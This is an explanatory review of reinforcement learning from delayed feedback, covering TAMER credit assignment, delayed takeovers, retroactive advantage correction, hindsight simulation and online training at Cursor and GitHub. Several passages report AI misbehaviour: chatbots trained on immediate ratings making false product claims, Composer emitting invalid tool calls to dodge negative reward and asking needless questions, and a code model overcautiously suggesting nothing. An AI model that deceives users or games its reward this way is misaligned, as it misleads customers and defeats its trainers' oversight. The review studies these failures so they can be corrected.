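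The trainer still needs time to react. Knox and Stone report that a trainer can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when several occur each second. In their Tetris experiment, any key the trainer pressed while a piece was falling counted toward the placement of the previous piece, so its target was clear. For a simulated car that had to climb a hill, they told trainers to respond very shortly after the behaviour, and never to an action they only expected. When actions come more often than about once a second, Knox and Stone recommend dividing the credit for each press among several recent actions.

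The division uses a probability distribution of reaction times. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the trainer's response.
2. When the trainer presses a key, the program looks back over the recent actions. An action that took place between u and v seconds earlier gets a credit equal to the integral of f from u to v, which is the estimated chance that the press was meant for it.
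3. The program multiplies the press (+1 or −1) by this credit and adds the result to the action's label. If the trainer pressed several times, the contributions add up.
4. The program adjusts Ĥ to bring its prediction closer to the label.

For f, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, used a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28 seconds, following a suggestion by TAMER's creators. Its most likely delay is 0.28 seconds and its mean is 0.56 seconds. The chance that the delay is at most t seconds is

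1 − (1 + t/0.28) exp(−t/0.28).

Suppose a robot takes an action every 0.4 seconds, and the trainer presses "good" just as one of them ends.

| Action | Seconds before the press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.4 | 42% |
| One before | 0.4 to 0.8 | 36% |
| Two before | 0.8 to 1.2 | 15% |
| Three before | 1.2 to 1.6 | 5% |
| All earlier actions | more than 1.6 | 2% |

If this trainer happens to take a full second to react, the action she meant gets 15% of the credit and the two actions after it together get 78%. Over many presses, such errors partly cancel out if different actions follow the good one. If the robot always brakes after a good turn, every press for the turn also rewards the braking.

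The same distribution divides credit differently when actions last longer. In the game that Knierim and colleagues used, the player moved once every 1.25 seconds, so 94% of the credit would go to the latest move. Their teachers said "yes" or "no" over the internet, with network delays that averaged less than 1.25 seconds. Even a delay that short could make the feedback arrive during the next move, and a distribution of human reaction times doesn't account for network delays.

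Developers can also apply the credit in different ways, which Poole and Lee (2021) review in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*. TAMER scales the reward itself, so an action with 36% of the credit for a "good" gets the label 0.36. A program can instead keep +1 as the label and give that example 36% of the usual weight in the loss. The choice matters for an action that the trainer never judges, such as the braking after the turn. The model learns from scaled rewards that braking is mildly good, whereas with weighted examples it learns more slowly but eventually predicts the full +1 if nothing contradicts the label. Many programs treat every recent action as equally likely to be the target. According to Poole and Lee, researchers have hardly explored which distribution works best.

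TAMER does not learn from moments when the trainer presses no key, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so the same action earns less approval later. If so, an early key press can become a stale label even if the program credited it to the right action, and modeling the distribution of reaction times cannot correct for that.

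### What if a program treats late feedback as immediate?

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested this with a simulated trainer. A program had to find a goal five steps away in a maze of 8 by 8 squares. The trainer gave +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the goal and −1 for any other move. Feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one move late with probability 0.6 and two moves late with probability 0.1.

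The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each action. It learned only from the maze's own rewards, which were +1 at the goal and −0.01 for every step. A second version added the trainer's feedback to the reward for the latest move. This version learned better than the baseline when the feedback came without delay, but only about as well when it was delayed.

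Arakawa and colleagues' own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps the two kinds of reward apart. One network estimates Q, the future reward from the maze, and another estimates H, the trainer's feedback. The program picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a).

The weight α_h shrinks by 0.01% at each step, so the trainer's influence halves about every 6,900 steps. Since a developer wouldn't know the true distribution of delays, the program treated the last three moves as equally likely targets. It did better than the other methods both when feedback was late and when it was rare.

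The result shows that delay can remove the benefit of feedback, but it is weaker evidence for the value of spreading the credit. Attaching every response to the latest move puts 30% of the credit on the right move. Spreading it equally over three moves puts 33% there, and even weighting the moves by the true delay probabilities would have put only 46% there (0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1²). DQN-TAMER's advantage therefore probably comes more from the separate network and its fading influence, which limit the damage from misplaced feedback. The simulated trainer was also simpler than a person. It ignored walls when measuring distance, so it would give negative feedback on a necessary detour.

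### When the trainer takes over too late

A trainer can also take control instead of pressing a button. For example, a person supervising a self-driving car takes the wheel when it makes a mistake. The developer then trains the policy to imitate what the person did. A late takeover blurs the credit and also leaves out examples the policy needs. If the car drifts off the road and the supervisor reacts just before it hits a tree, the data include an example of avoiding a tree from two metres away, but none of correcting the drift when it began.

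Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much such delays hurt learning on a simulated humanoid robot. Because the robot is too hard for people to control, an expert program took over whenever the policy's recent errors added up to more than a set tolerance. Raising the tolerance delayed the takeover. The researchers used the same standard imitation method, HG-DAgger, to train policies on three datasets of equal size.

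| Takeovers in the training data | Reward | Early terminations, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4,165 | 2.1 |
| Average delay | 3,714 | 4.3 |
| Late | 3,343 | 6.7 |

Late takeovers reduced the reward by a fifth and tripled early terminations. This comparison isolates the effect of delay better than the maze experiment does, because the training method and amount of data stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to infer which actions had made the takeover necessary. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, has four steps:

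1. After a takeover, the expert rates how late it was on a four-point scale. Level 1 means that the policy had made only a minor mistake, and level 4 means that a crash had already happened or the expert could no longer prevent it.
2. The program pairs a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover with a stretch that did not. If the expert's tolerance was at least as high in the first stretch as in the second, the first must contain more error, because it exceeded the higher limit while the second stayed below the lower one.
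3. The program fits a cost c(s, a) for each action in each situation. If the costs in the two stretches add up to C₁ and C₂, the model gives probability exp(C₁) / [exp(C₁) + exp(C₂)] that the first stretch is worse, and training raises this probability for the pairs from step 2. The program also adds random changes to the expert's own actions and trains the cost function to predict the size of each change.
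4. The policy then learns to imitate the expert where the expert was in control, and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

Unlike TAMER, this method doesn't fix in advance how far back to assign blame. An action that appears often before takeovers and rarely elsewhere gets a high cost, however many steps before the takeover it occurred. A harmless action just before a takeover can still get a low cost, because it also appears in many stretches without a takeover. The method covers only a limited window before each takeover, so it can't assign blame to anything earlier.

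People supervised the policy in a simulated highway test, where an early end usually means a crash or leaving the road.

| Training method | Distance travelled | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Penalise the states just before a takeover | 130 | 100% |
| New method, using the planned level of delay | 706 | 58% |
| New method, using the expert's rating of the delay | 928 | 34% |

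The method in the second row assumes that takeovers are prompt, so it treats a driver's inaction as approval of whatever the car was doing. Zhu and colleagues blame this assumption for the crashes. The last two rows show how much a rough estimate of the delay helps. In the third row, the program used the tolerance the researchers had asked for, and in the fourth it used what the expert later reported. The new method also learned from extra unsupervised driving, and without that driving 50% of the runs ended early.

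The gains were smaller elsewhere. At a simulated intersection, the new method completed 51% of left turns, compared with 52% for HG-DAgger, although fewer of its runs ended early (40% against 45%). On the humanoid robot with late takeovers, it raised the reward from about 3,340 to 3,863, recovering roughly 60% of the reward lost to the delay. That share is uncertain because results varied by about 300 points. Prompt takeovers still worked better than late ones with a correction.

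### A verdict that returns after several updates

In reinforcement learning for language models, each small change to the policy is called an update. A reward model can score an answer at once, but other judgements take longer. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) lists slower sources, including programs that run generated code, groups of large models that act as judges, and people who review difficult cases from a queue. Their verdicts can arrive several updates after the policy wrote the answer.

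In the simplest kind of training, called a policy gradient, an answer a to a prompt s pushes the model's parameters by

A × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. The advantage A is the reward minus what the developer's baseline predicted. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Widely used methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) build on this rule and limit how far one update can move the policy.

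A developer can ignore late verdicts and train on the fast reward alone. This avoids the delay but leaves the fast reward's errors in place. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy will learn to write them, and reviewers' objections will not affect training.

Waiting for every verdict solves that problem but slows training. In Raj's benchmark, where the delay averaged 25 updates, waiting made training take 26 times as long. If reviewers return their verdicts the next morning, the computers are idle overnight.

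The developer can also continue training but cap how far the policy that writes answers may fall behind the one being trained. Raj describes two systems that do this, Asynchronous RLHF and AReaL, in which some computers write answers while others train the policy. These systems deal with answers that reach the trainer late, but a developer could apply the same rule to verdicts and discard any that take more than, say, four updates. If hard cases take reviewers longest, the cap would disproportionately remove the verdicts that the fast reward was least able to replace.

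### Adding the difference to a later update

Retroactive Advantage Correction, which Raj presented in 2026, neither waits nor discards. Training continues with the fast reward, and a queue keeps track of the answers whose slow verdict is still pending. When a verdict arrives, the program calculates

correction = age weight × clipped probability ratio × (late reward − fast reward)

and adds it to an advantage in the next update. Earlier updates stay as they were.

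The last factor is the error in the fast reward, which is the only part the policy has not yet learned from. The probability ratio is the chance that the current policy would give the old answer, divided by the chance when it was written, and is capped at 1. The age weight is exp(−delay/1,000), with the delay measured in updates, so it stays close to 1 for ordinary delays.

Suppose the reward model gives an answer 0.4, and five updates later a reviewer gives it 0.9. The policy has become less likely to write that answer, with a probability of 8% instead of 10%, so the ratio is 0.8. The correction is

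0.995 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.4) ≈ 0.40.

If the reviewer had instead given 0.4 to an answer that the reward model scored at 0.9, the correction would have been −0.40.

### Which answer does the correction reinforce?

For the corrected policy to become more likely to give the answer the reviewer liked, the 0.40 has to multiply ∇ log π for that old answer. Raj's description suggests that the method instead adds the correction to the advantage of the later update. The only change to existing software is an addition to the list of advantages. In a test on real text, the formula adds the difference for an earlier prompt to the score of whichever prompt is current when the verdict arrives. According to an appendix, the method uses the earlier policy's stored probabilities. This could mean that the old answer enters the update after all, but the formulas don't include such a step.

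Take the formulas literally, and suppose the reviewed answer was about tax law while the current prompt asks for a poem. The update then makes the new poem more likely because a tax answer was better than it had seemed. On average this has no effect at all. The correction c doesn't depend on which poem the policy happens to write, so its expected push is

c × Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = c × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = c × ∇ 1 = 0,

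where the sums run over all possible poems. A good poem and a bad one get the same bonus, so the policy learns nothing about either, and the correction only makes the update noisier. (PPO's limits on each update make this approximate in practice.)

The problem might not show up in a small benchmark. With only six combinations of situation and action, each soon comes up again, and a correction stored for it can then be applied to the right one. But a language model almost never writes the same long answer twice, so a correction stored for one exact answer would almost never be used again.

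Raj's test on real text fits the literal reading. It used 500 fixed answers from a language model, a slow scorer that served as the standard, and a fast scorer with random, untrained settings. With a constant delay of five steps, the correction reduced the error in the advantages by a factor of 1.38. With two kinds of variable delay, the factors were 0.96 and 1.02, so the error hardly changed. The correction did bring the direction of the advantages closer to the standard, raising the cosine similarity from −0.22 to between 0.58 and 0.73. This is probably because the two scorers differed in their average score. Adding the difference between their scores on any other answer corrects the average, but it doesn't show which answers are better.

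### Does the theorem hold when the policy moves?

Raj proves that the corrections add up, on average, to

(1 − η) × total of (late reward − fast reward),

where η is the share of the weight that never comes back, because some verdicts get lost or the age weight is below 1. With η at zero, the corrections make up the whole difference. The theorem concerns the sum of the corrections, so it would hold even if every one of them went to the wrong answer.

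It also assumes that the clipped ratio averages 1 for every prompt and answer. Consider a prompt with two possible answers, A and B. The old policy gave each with probability 50%, and the present one gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and clipping reduces the 1.6 to 1. Over answers from the old policy, the average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

In general, a ratio clipped at 1 averages 1 minus the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of answers. Here that distance is 0.3. The average is therefore 1 only if the policy has not changed. Raj derives the same formula in an appendix and treats the theorem's condition as an approximation that holds when drift is small.

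The loss is larger for some answers than for others. Suppose the fast reward gave A 0.9 and B 0.4, which is why the policy moved toward A, and the reviewers then give A 0.4 and B 0.9. The correction for A, which the fast reward overrated, keeps its full weight and is 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The correction for B, which the fast reward underrated, loses more than half its weight and is only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. These two corrections average −0.15, whereas the theorem would give an average of zero. The method is therefore weakest where the fast reward has already taught the policy to avoid a good answer.

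Without the clip, the ratio would average exactly 1 over the old policy's answers. But an answer that has become 50 times as likely would count 50 times, and a few such answers could dominate an update. A higher cap brings the average closer to 1 but makes updates noisier.

### The 47.9-fold reduction

Raj tested the method on an artificial decision problem with three states, two actions and a known best policy. A fast reward contained random noise, and two delayed rewards were accurate. The bias in the table is the distance between the resulting policy and the best one, measured with an average delay of 25 updates.

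| Treatment of late rewards | Bias | Reduction | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.045 | none | 1 |
| Wait for them | 0.0017 | 27.1-fold | 26 |
| Retroactive Advantage Correction | 0.0009 | 47.9-fold | 1 |

The late correction's apparent advantage over waiting is surprising, because waiting gives every update the true reward on time. In Raj's other tests, the whole difference came from the age weight. When he removed it, the reduction fell to 27.1-fold, the same as for waiting. But the age weight makes the corrections slightly too small, which should increase the bias according to the theorem. The two results may not differ, because their 95% intervals overlap, running from 20.9 to 151.3 for the full method and from 20.3 to 98.7 for waiting. The benchmark supports the claim that the method can match waiting in a fraction of the time, but gives little reason to think it does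 better.

Reducing a verdict's weight too quickly as it ages is harmful. Another method in the same test halved the weight with every update, so a verdict that came five updates late counted 3% as much as an immediate one, and the bias fell only 1.5-fold.

The figure of 47.9 is also near the top of the range. The reduction averaged 17.9-fold across five randomly generated problems with three states and two actions, and 4.65-fold for problems with 20 states and 8 actions. The shape of the delay distribution mattered little, as five distributions with an average delay of about 20 updates all gave reductions of about 9-fold, although none of them allowed a delay above 200.

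In all these tests the probability ratio stayed at 1, as if the policy did not change between the answer and the verdict, so they don't test how well the ratio handles such changes. Raj has not yet trained a language model with the method and names this as the next experiment.

### Keeping the old answer

A developer can make sure the correction applies to the right answer by storing the old answer with its prompt and original probability. When the verdict arrives, the program includes that answer in the next update and multiplies the answer's ∇ log π by the correction. In the earlier example, the tax answer would then become more likely and the poem would be unaffected. Processing the old text again takes more computation than adding a number to a list, but much less time than stopping the training for 25 updates. The ratio still reduces the effect of praise for answers that the policy has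 learned to avoid.

The late verdict can also be used to train the reward model instead of the policy. The answer's text doesn't change, so the answer and its verdict remain a valid training example as long as the reviewers' standards stay the same. TAMER similarly fits a model, Ĥ, to the trainer's responses and uses its predictions to guide actions. If the reward model scored the tax answer too low, training on the verdict can raise its scores for similar answers in every later update, without any probability ratio. The correction then depends on how well the reward model generalises, and the reviewed answers come from an older policy, so they may not resemble what the current one writes.

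## Is a later judgement a better training signal than an immediate one?

Matching later judgements to the answers they concern takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if they are better than immediate ones. Suppose a chatbot helps a customer choose a television. If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, she has to predict whether she will like the television, mostly from what the chatbot told her, so a false claim can raise the rating. If she rates it a month later, she has used the television and knows whether the claim was true. But by then the company may have replaced the chatbot several times, and her rating describes answers that the current one might not give.

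A developer can avoid waiting a month for a judgement by simulating what would happen in that time. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for their judgement. Companies that make coding tools use real users' reactions instead and have cut the wait to a few hours.

### A chatbot that sells televisions

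Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot gives advice: shopping online, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each conversation concerns three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the whole list, in which some features are "not specified". The customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

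The customer's true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase does not meet her requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In one of the paper's examples, she needs a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while B costs $1,010 and its resolution is unspecified. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Buying B gives −1 if an unspecified feature counts as missing.

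The training data came from a simulation:

1. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who consults the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy.
2. For immediate feedback, the same model then picks the store whose service was more satisfactory.
3. For hindsight feedback, it first learns whether the purchase meets the requirement, and then picks a store.
4. The developer trains a smaller model, the chatbot, to produce conversations like the preferred ones.

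The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each setting, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They trained the chatbots with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The table gives the shopping results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
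|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training with immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered average utility to −0.71, while training with simulated hindsight raised both. Only unsuitable purchases have negative utility, so this average means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

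In one conversation, a customer asked for 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did. In the example with prices, the first chatbot recommended B as the cheapest 8K television, and the second recommended C.

After hindsight training, the chatbot still scored only 0.18. A perfect adviser would score about 0.70 if a required feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, because about 70% of conversations would then include a suitable option. Part of the shortfall may arise because, in most of the experiments, the simulated customer learned only whether the item she bought was suitable. In one case, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer wanted, at $770 and $950. The chatbot told her that the $950 one was the only suitable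 option, and she bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the statement was also false. The customer had no reason to complain, because her dishwasher did have adjustable racks.

### Were real customers fooled too?

The researchers then tested two chatbots, trained with DPO from a newer base model (Llama-3-8B), with 200 people recruited online. Each participant shopped for one item with one of the chatbots and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. After that, buyers could keep or return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

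| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally pleased with both chatbots when they first rated them, and their ratings differed only after they learned what they had bought. The first rating was correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other one. An immediate rating may therefore be informative while a chatbot is honest and stop being informative once training has made it misleading.

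The study also gives some reason to doubt that human ratings would have encouraged false claims as strongly as simulated ones did. The simulated customers rated the misleading chatbot far above the honest one (0.97 against 0.41), whereas real people's ratings differed by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The two comparisons used different base models and training methods, so the contrast is only suggestive. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same store as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, but a sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

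The difference in utility is large, but less certain than the reported p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ suggests. Treating all 200 participants as independent gives about that value, but they shared ten shopping scenarios and read replies generated in advance, so the study covers few distinct conversations.

### What if the simulator is biased?

A simulated outcome can be wrong, so it is not obvious why it should beat a customer's own prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that the source of the error matters more than its size. Let c be the conversation, a the customer's purchase, s the true features of the goods, and U(s, a) the value of the purchase. Before the outcome, the customer's rating reflects

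sum over s of b(s | c) × U(s, a),

where b(s | c) is what she believes after the conversation. After a simulated outcome, it reflects

sum over s of P(s) × U(s, a),

where P(s) comes from the simulator. A false claim can raise the first sum by changing her beliefs. It can't change P(s) if the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so it can affect the second sum only by changing what she buys. Even if the simulator is inaccurate, they conclude, the chatbot "has no incentive to distort" its errors.

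An invented case shows how far this protection goes. A customer wants 8K resolution and the only television lacks it. If the chatbot truthfully tells her so, she buys nothing and the reward is 0. If it claims that the television has 8K, she buys it. Suppose the simulator overlooks a missing feature with probability e, so that the customer appears satisfied (+1) with that probability and disappointed (−1) otherwise. The average reward for the false claim is

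e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1.

| How the reward arises | Average reward for the false claim | Reward for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating by a customer who believes the claim | +1 | 0 |
| Simulator that is always right | −1 | 0 |
| Simulator that overlooks 20% of missing features | −0.6 | 0 |
| Simulator that overlooks 60% of missing features | +0.2 | 0 |
| Simulator that reads the claim and believes it 90% of the time | +0.8 | 0 |

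Moderate errors in the simulator weaken the penalty for a false claim, but honesty is still the better policy. With an error rate above one half, the false claim earns a higher reward than honesty, even though the simulator never saw the conversation. The simulator's independence prevents the chatbot from creating errors in it, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit errors that are already there.

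A low average error rate doesn't rule this out. Suppose the shop sells ten kinds of goods in equal numbers, and the simulator fails to detect 60% of missing features in refrigerators and 10% in everything else. Its average error rate is only 15%, but a chatbot trained on its outcomes would learn to make false claims about refrigerators and tell the truth about the rest.

Liang and colleagues did not test a simulator with a deliberate bias of this kind. Their closest test used the chatbot's own base model, Llama-2-7B, which simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model. With PPO, utility was 0.12 with the 7B simulator and 0.18 with the 70B one, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that the method tolerates a weak simulator when the outcome is easy to work out, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, which the simulator can check in a list. A simulator that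 has to predict how a career change will turn out can't look up the answer, and may well be too optimistic about the same choices as the chatbot.

Simulated hindsight also covers only a limited number of steps. The paper proves that a verdict on the first N steps approaches the verdict on the whole future as N grows, with an error bound proportional to γ^(N+1), where γ is the weight of each step's value relative to the previous step's. If γ is 0.99 per day, 30 days of hindsight could still miss up to 73% of the total value, and 300 days up to 5%. The proof does not account for mistakes by the simulator.

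### The user's next message

A real consequence of an answer sometimes appears within seconds. If a user asks for a yes or no and gets a paragraph, the next message may repeat the instruction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats such messages as hindsight. Its method gives the model the original conversation and the follow-up, then recalculates the probability of each word in the old answer. If a word has become less probable, it probably contributed to the problem, and training makes it less likely.

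This signal requires no simulator and little waiting, and it indicates which part of the answer was wrong. But users can object only to errors they notice. The customer who believes that her television has 8K resolution may write "thank you", and training on that reply would reinforce the error.

### Retraining every few hours

Programmers usually notice more than that customer, because they can run the code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains on what programmers do next. Its figures, like GitHub's below, are company claims published without sample sizes or margins of error.

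Cursor started with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit while she types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting users' reactions to it took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of typing, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The gain was mostly that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

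In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours. This keeps the training data close to what the current model produces, which reduces the need to correct updates for late rewards.

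The post does not fully describe the reward. Part of it comes from the edits the model makes, and the reported results suggest what else the company tracks. In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't state how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, or whether the percentages are relative changes.

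Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit. By then a programmer may have run the code and seen an error message, which is evidence of a fault no matter how the model described its work. In this respect her response resembles hindsight feedback, but for faults that an hour of use doesn't reveal, such as a security flaw, it resembles an immediate rating.

### When avoiding a verdict pays

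Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer raised its reward without helping users. Both involve verdicts that never arrived.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. The model then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. A real attempt earns an average of −0.4, while an invalid call has no effect on training, so training discourages only the real attempt. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

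The other problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never made it worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward. Tab's simplified reward also gives 0 for showing nothing, but there the company wanted fewer suggestions. A user typing her own code loses little when Tab shows nothing, while a user who has asked Composer for a change still needs it after answering questions.

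Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, who complain when the tool stops working for them. That is plausible for broken tool calls and needless questions, which users notice immediately. But Liang and colleagues also studied real people, who didn't mark down the misleading chatbot until they learned the outcome.

### A late record that taught the wrong lesson

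GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, had trouble with a later, more careful judgement. Copilot's next edit suggestions, like Tab, predict what a programmer will change next. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions*, GitHub reports that it first trained the model on its own pull requests. A pull request is a finished set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review, so the training data was code that had already been reviewed.

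The resulting model was too cautious. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line a user was typing, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a general language model without this training. GitHub attributes this to four gaps in the data. Pull requests show only the final state of the code, not the edits that led to it. They don't record the order of those edits, so the model can't learn when to make a change. They contain almost no cases where the right action is to change nothing, and they omit edits that programmers abandoned.

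The lack of examples of inaction is an odd explanation for a model that did too little, since it would more likely make a model do too much. The lack of unfinished code seems a better explanation, because a model that has seen only finished code has no examples of improving a half-written line. Either way, the reviewers' verdicts may have been sound, but they applied to a finished change, and the model had to act on an unfinished version that no reviewer had seen.

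GitHub replaced the pull requests with recordings of volunteers' editing sessions, and training on these produced its first model to beat the general ones. It later added reinforcement learning, with a large language model grading the suggestions. The table compares each release with the version it replaced. The last column is the product of the first two changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions, calculated |
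|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

As with Tab, the later gains came from showing fewer suggestions. GitHub wanted this in May, after users had complained of too many. But a higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a tool is more helpful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites research by Mozannar and colleagues which found that optimising the acceptance rate leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions.

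### Does accepted code stay?

Accepting a code suggestion is an immediate judgement, and programmers often reverse it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) found that users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions. The rate fell to 49.1% when the researchers excluded suggestions that users went on to edit by half or more, which removed about a quarter of the acceptances. GitHub now reports retention too. In *The road to better completions*, it claims 20% more "accepted and retained characters" for a new model, alongside a 12% higher acceptance rate.

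However, whether programmers accept a code suggestion can be a better measure than whether they keep the code. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared several measures of Copilot use with programmers' survey answers about their own productivity. The acceptance rate tracked reported productivity better than the persistence of the code did. The paper's explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites most of it. But the survey recorded how productive programmers felt, and that feeling could have the same faults as an immediate rating.

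Code that survives for weeks or months has been through more tests than code that survives for an hour. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code from merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, some by AI coding agents and some by people. In the first two weeks, programmers changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines in the same project (a ratio of 1.01). The ratio fell to 0.85 from day 14 to day 90, and to 0.65 after that. A developer who checked only the first two weeks would have missed the difference. Some of it may reflect when the code was merged, because much of the agents' code was newer.

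Training on survival would give a company more information, but it has several drawbacks, including delay. Among lines that somebody eventually changed, the median time to the change was about 40 days. Cursor could complete around 190 five-hour cycles in that time, so the label would describe the output of a very old version of the model.

Code survival would also be hard to interpret as a verdict on quality. Only 35.6% of the commits (recorded sets of changes) that modified agents' code were bug fixes, while 38.3% were improvements such as new features, so a reward for survival would penalise code because somebody built on it. Rahman and colleagues point out that code can also survive because nobody has found its defects yet. The reward could therefore favour obscure code that people are afraid to change.

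Much of the signal comes from factors other than the code's content. A file's size and recent changes predicted further modification with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a model that read the code. A developer would have to compare each edit's survival with that of edits to similar files to avoid rewarding the model for working in files that rarely change. Authorship records are also imperfect. In a sample of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, 67% contained substantive work only by the agent, 22% by both the agent and a person, and 6% only by a person.

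The choice of what to count can decide the result. If one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches, then 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the pull requests. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares agent code with human code in 88 ways. For agents that work under a programmer's supervision, mostly Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code changing sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did after allowing for similarities within a project. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference.

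The follow-up also casts doubt on the 35.6% figure, which came from keywords in commit messages. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly the level of agreement between two people.

### Train on the fast signal, test on the slow one

These problems are smaller if the developer uses survival to choose between models instead of to train them. Cursor does this with its agent harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and context. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor runs two versions side by side and compares their rates. Users of both versions extend code and reorganise files, so the effects of those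 changes largely cancel out if Cursor assigns users at random. In training, the same changes would add noise to the reward for each edit.

Such a test doesn't need a huge amount of data. Suppose 9.6% of changes disappear within two weeks under the old version and 8.3% under the new one. If the changes are independent of one another, about 7,600 per version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a widely used tool, the main drawback is the two-week wait.

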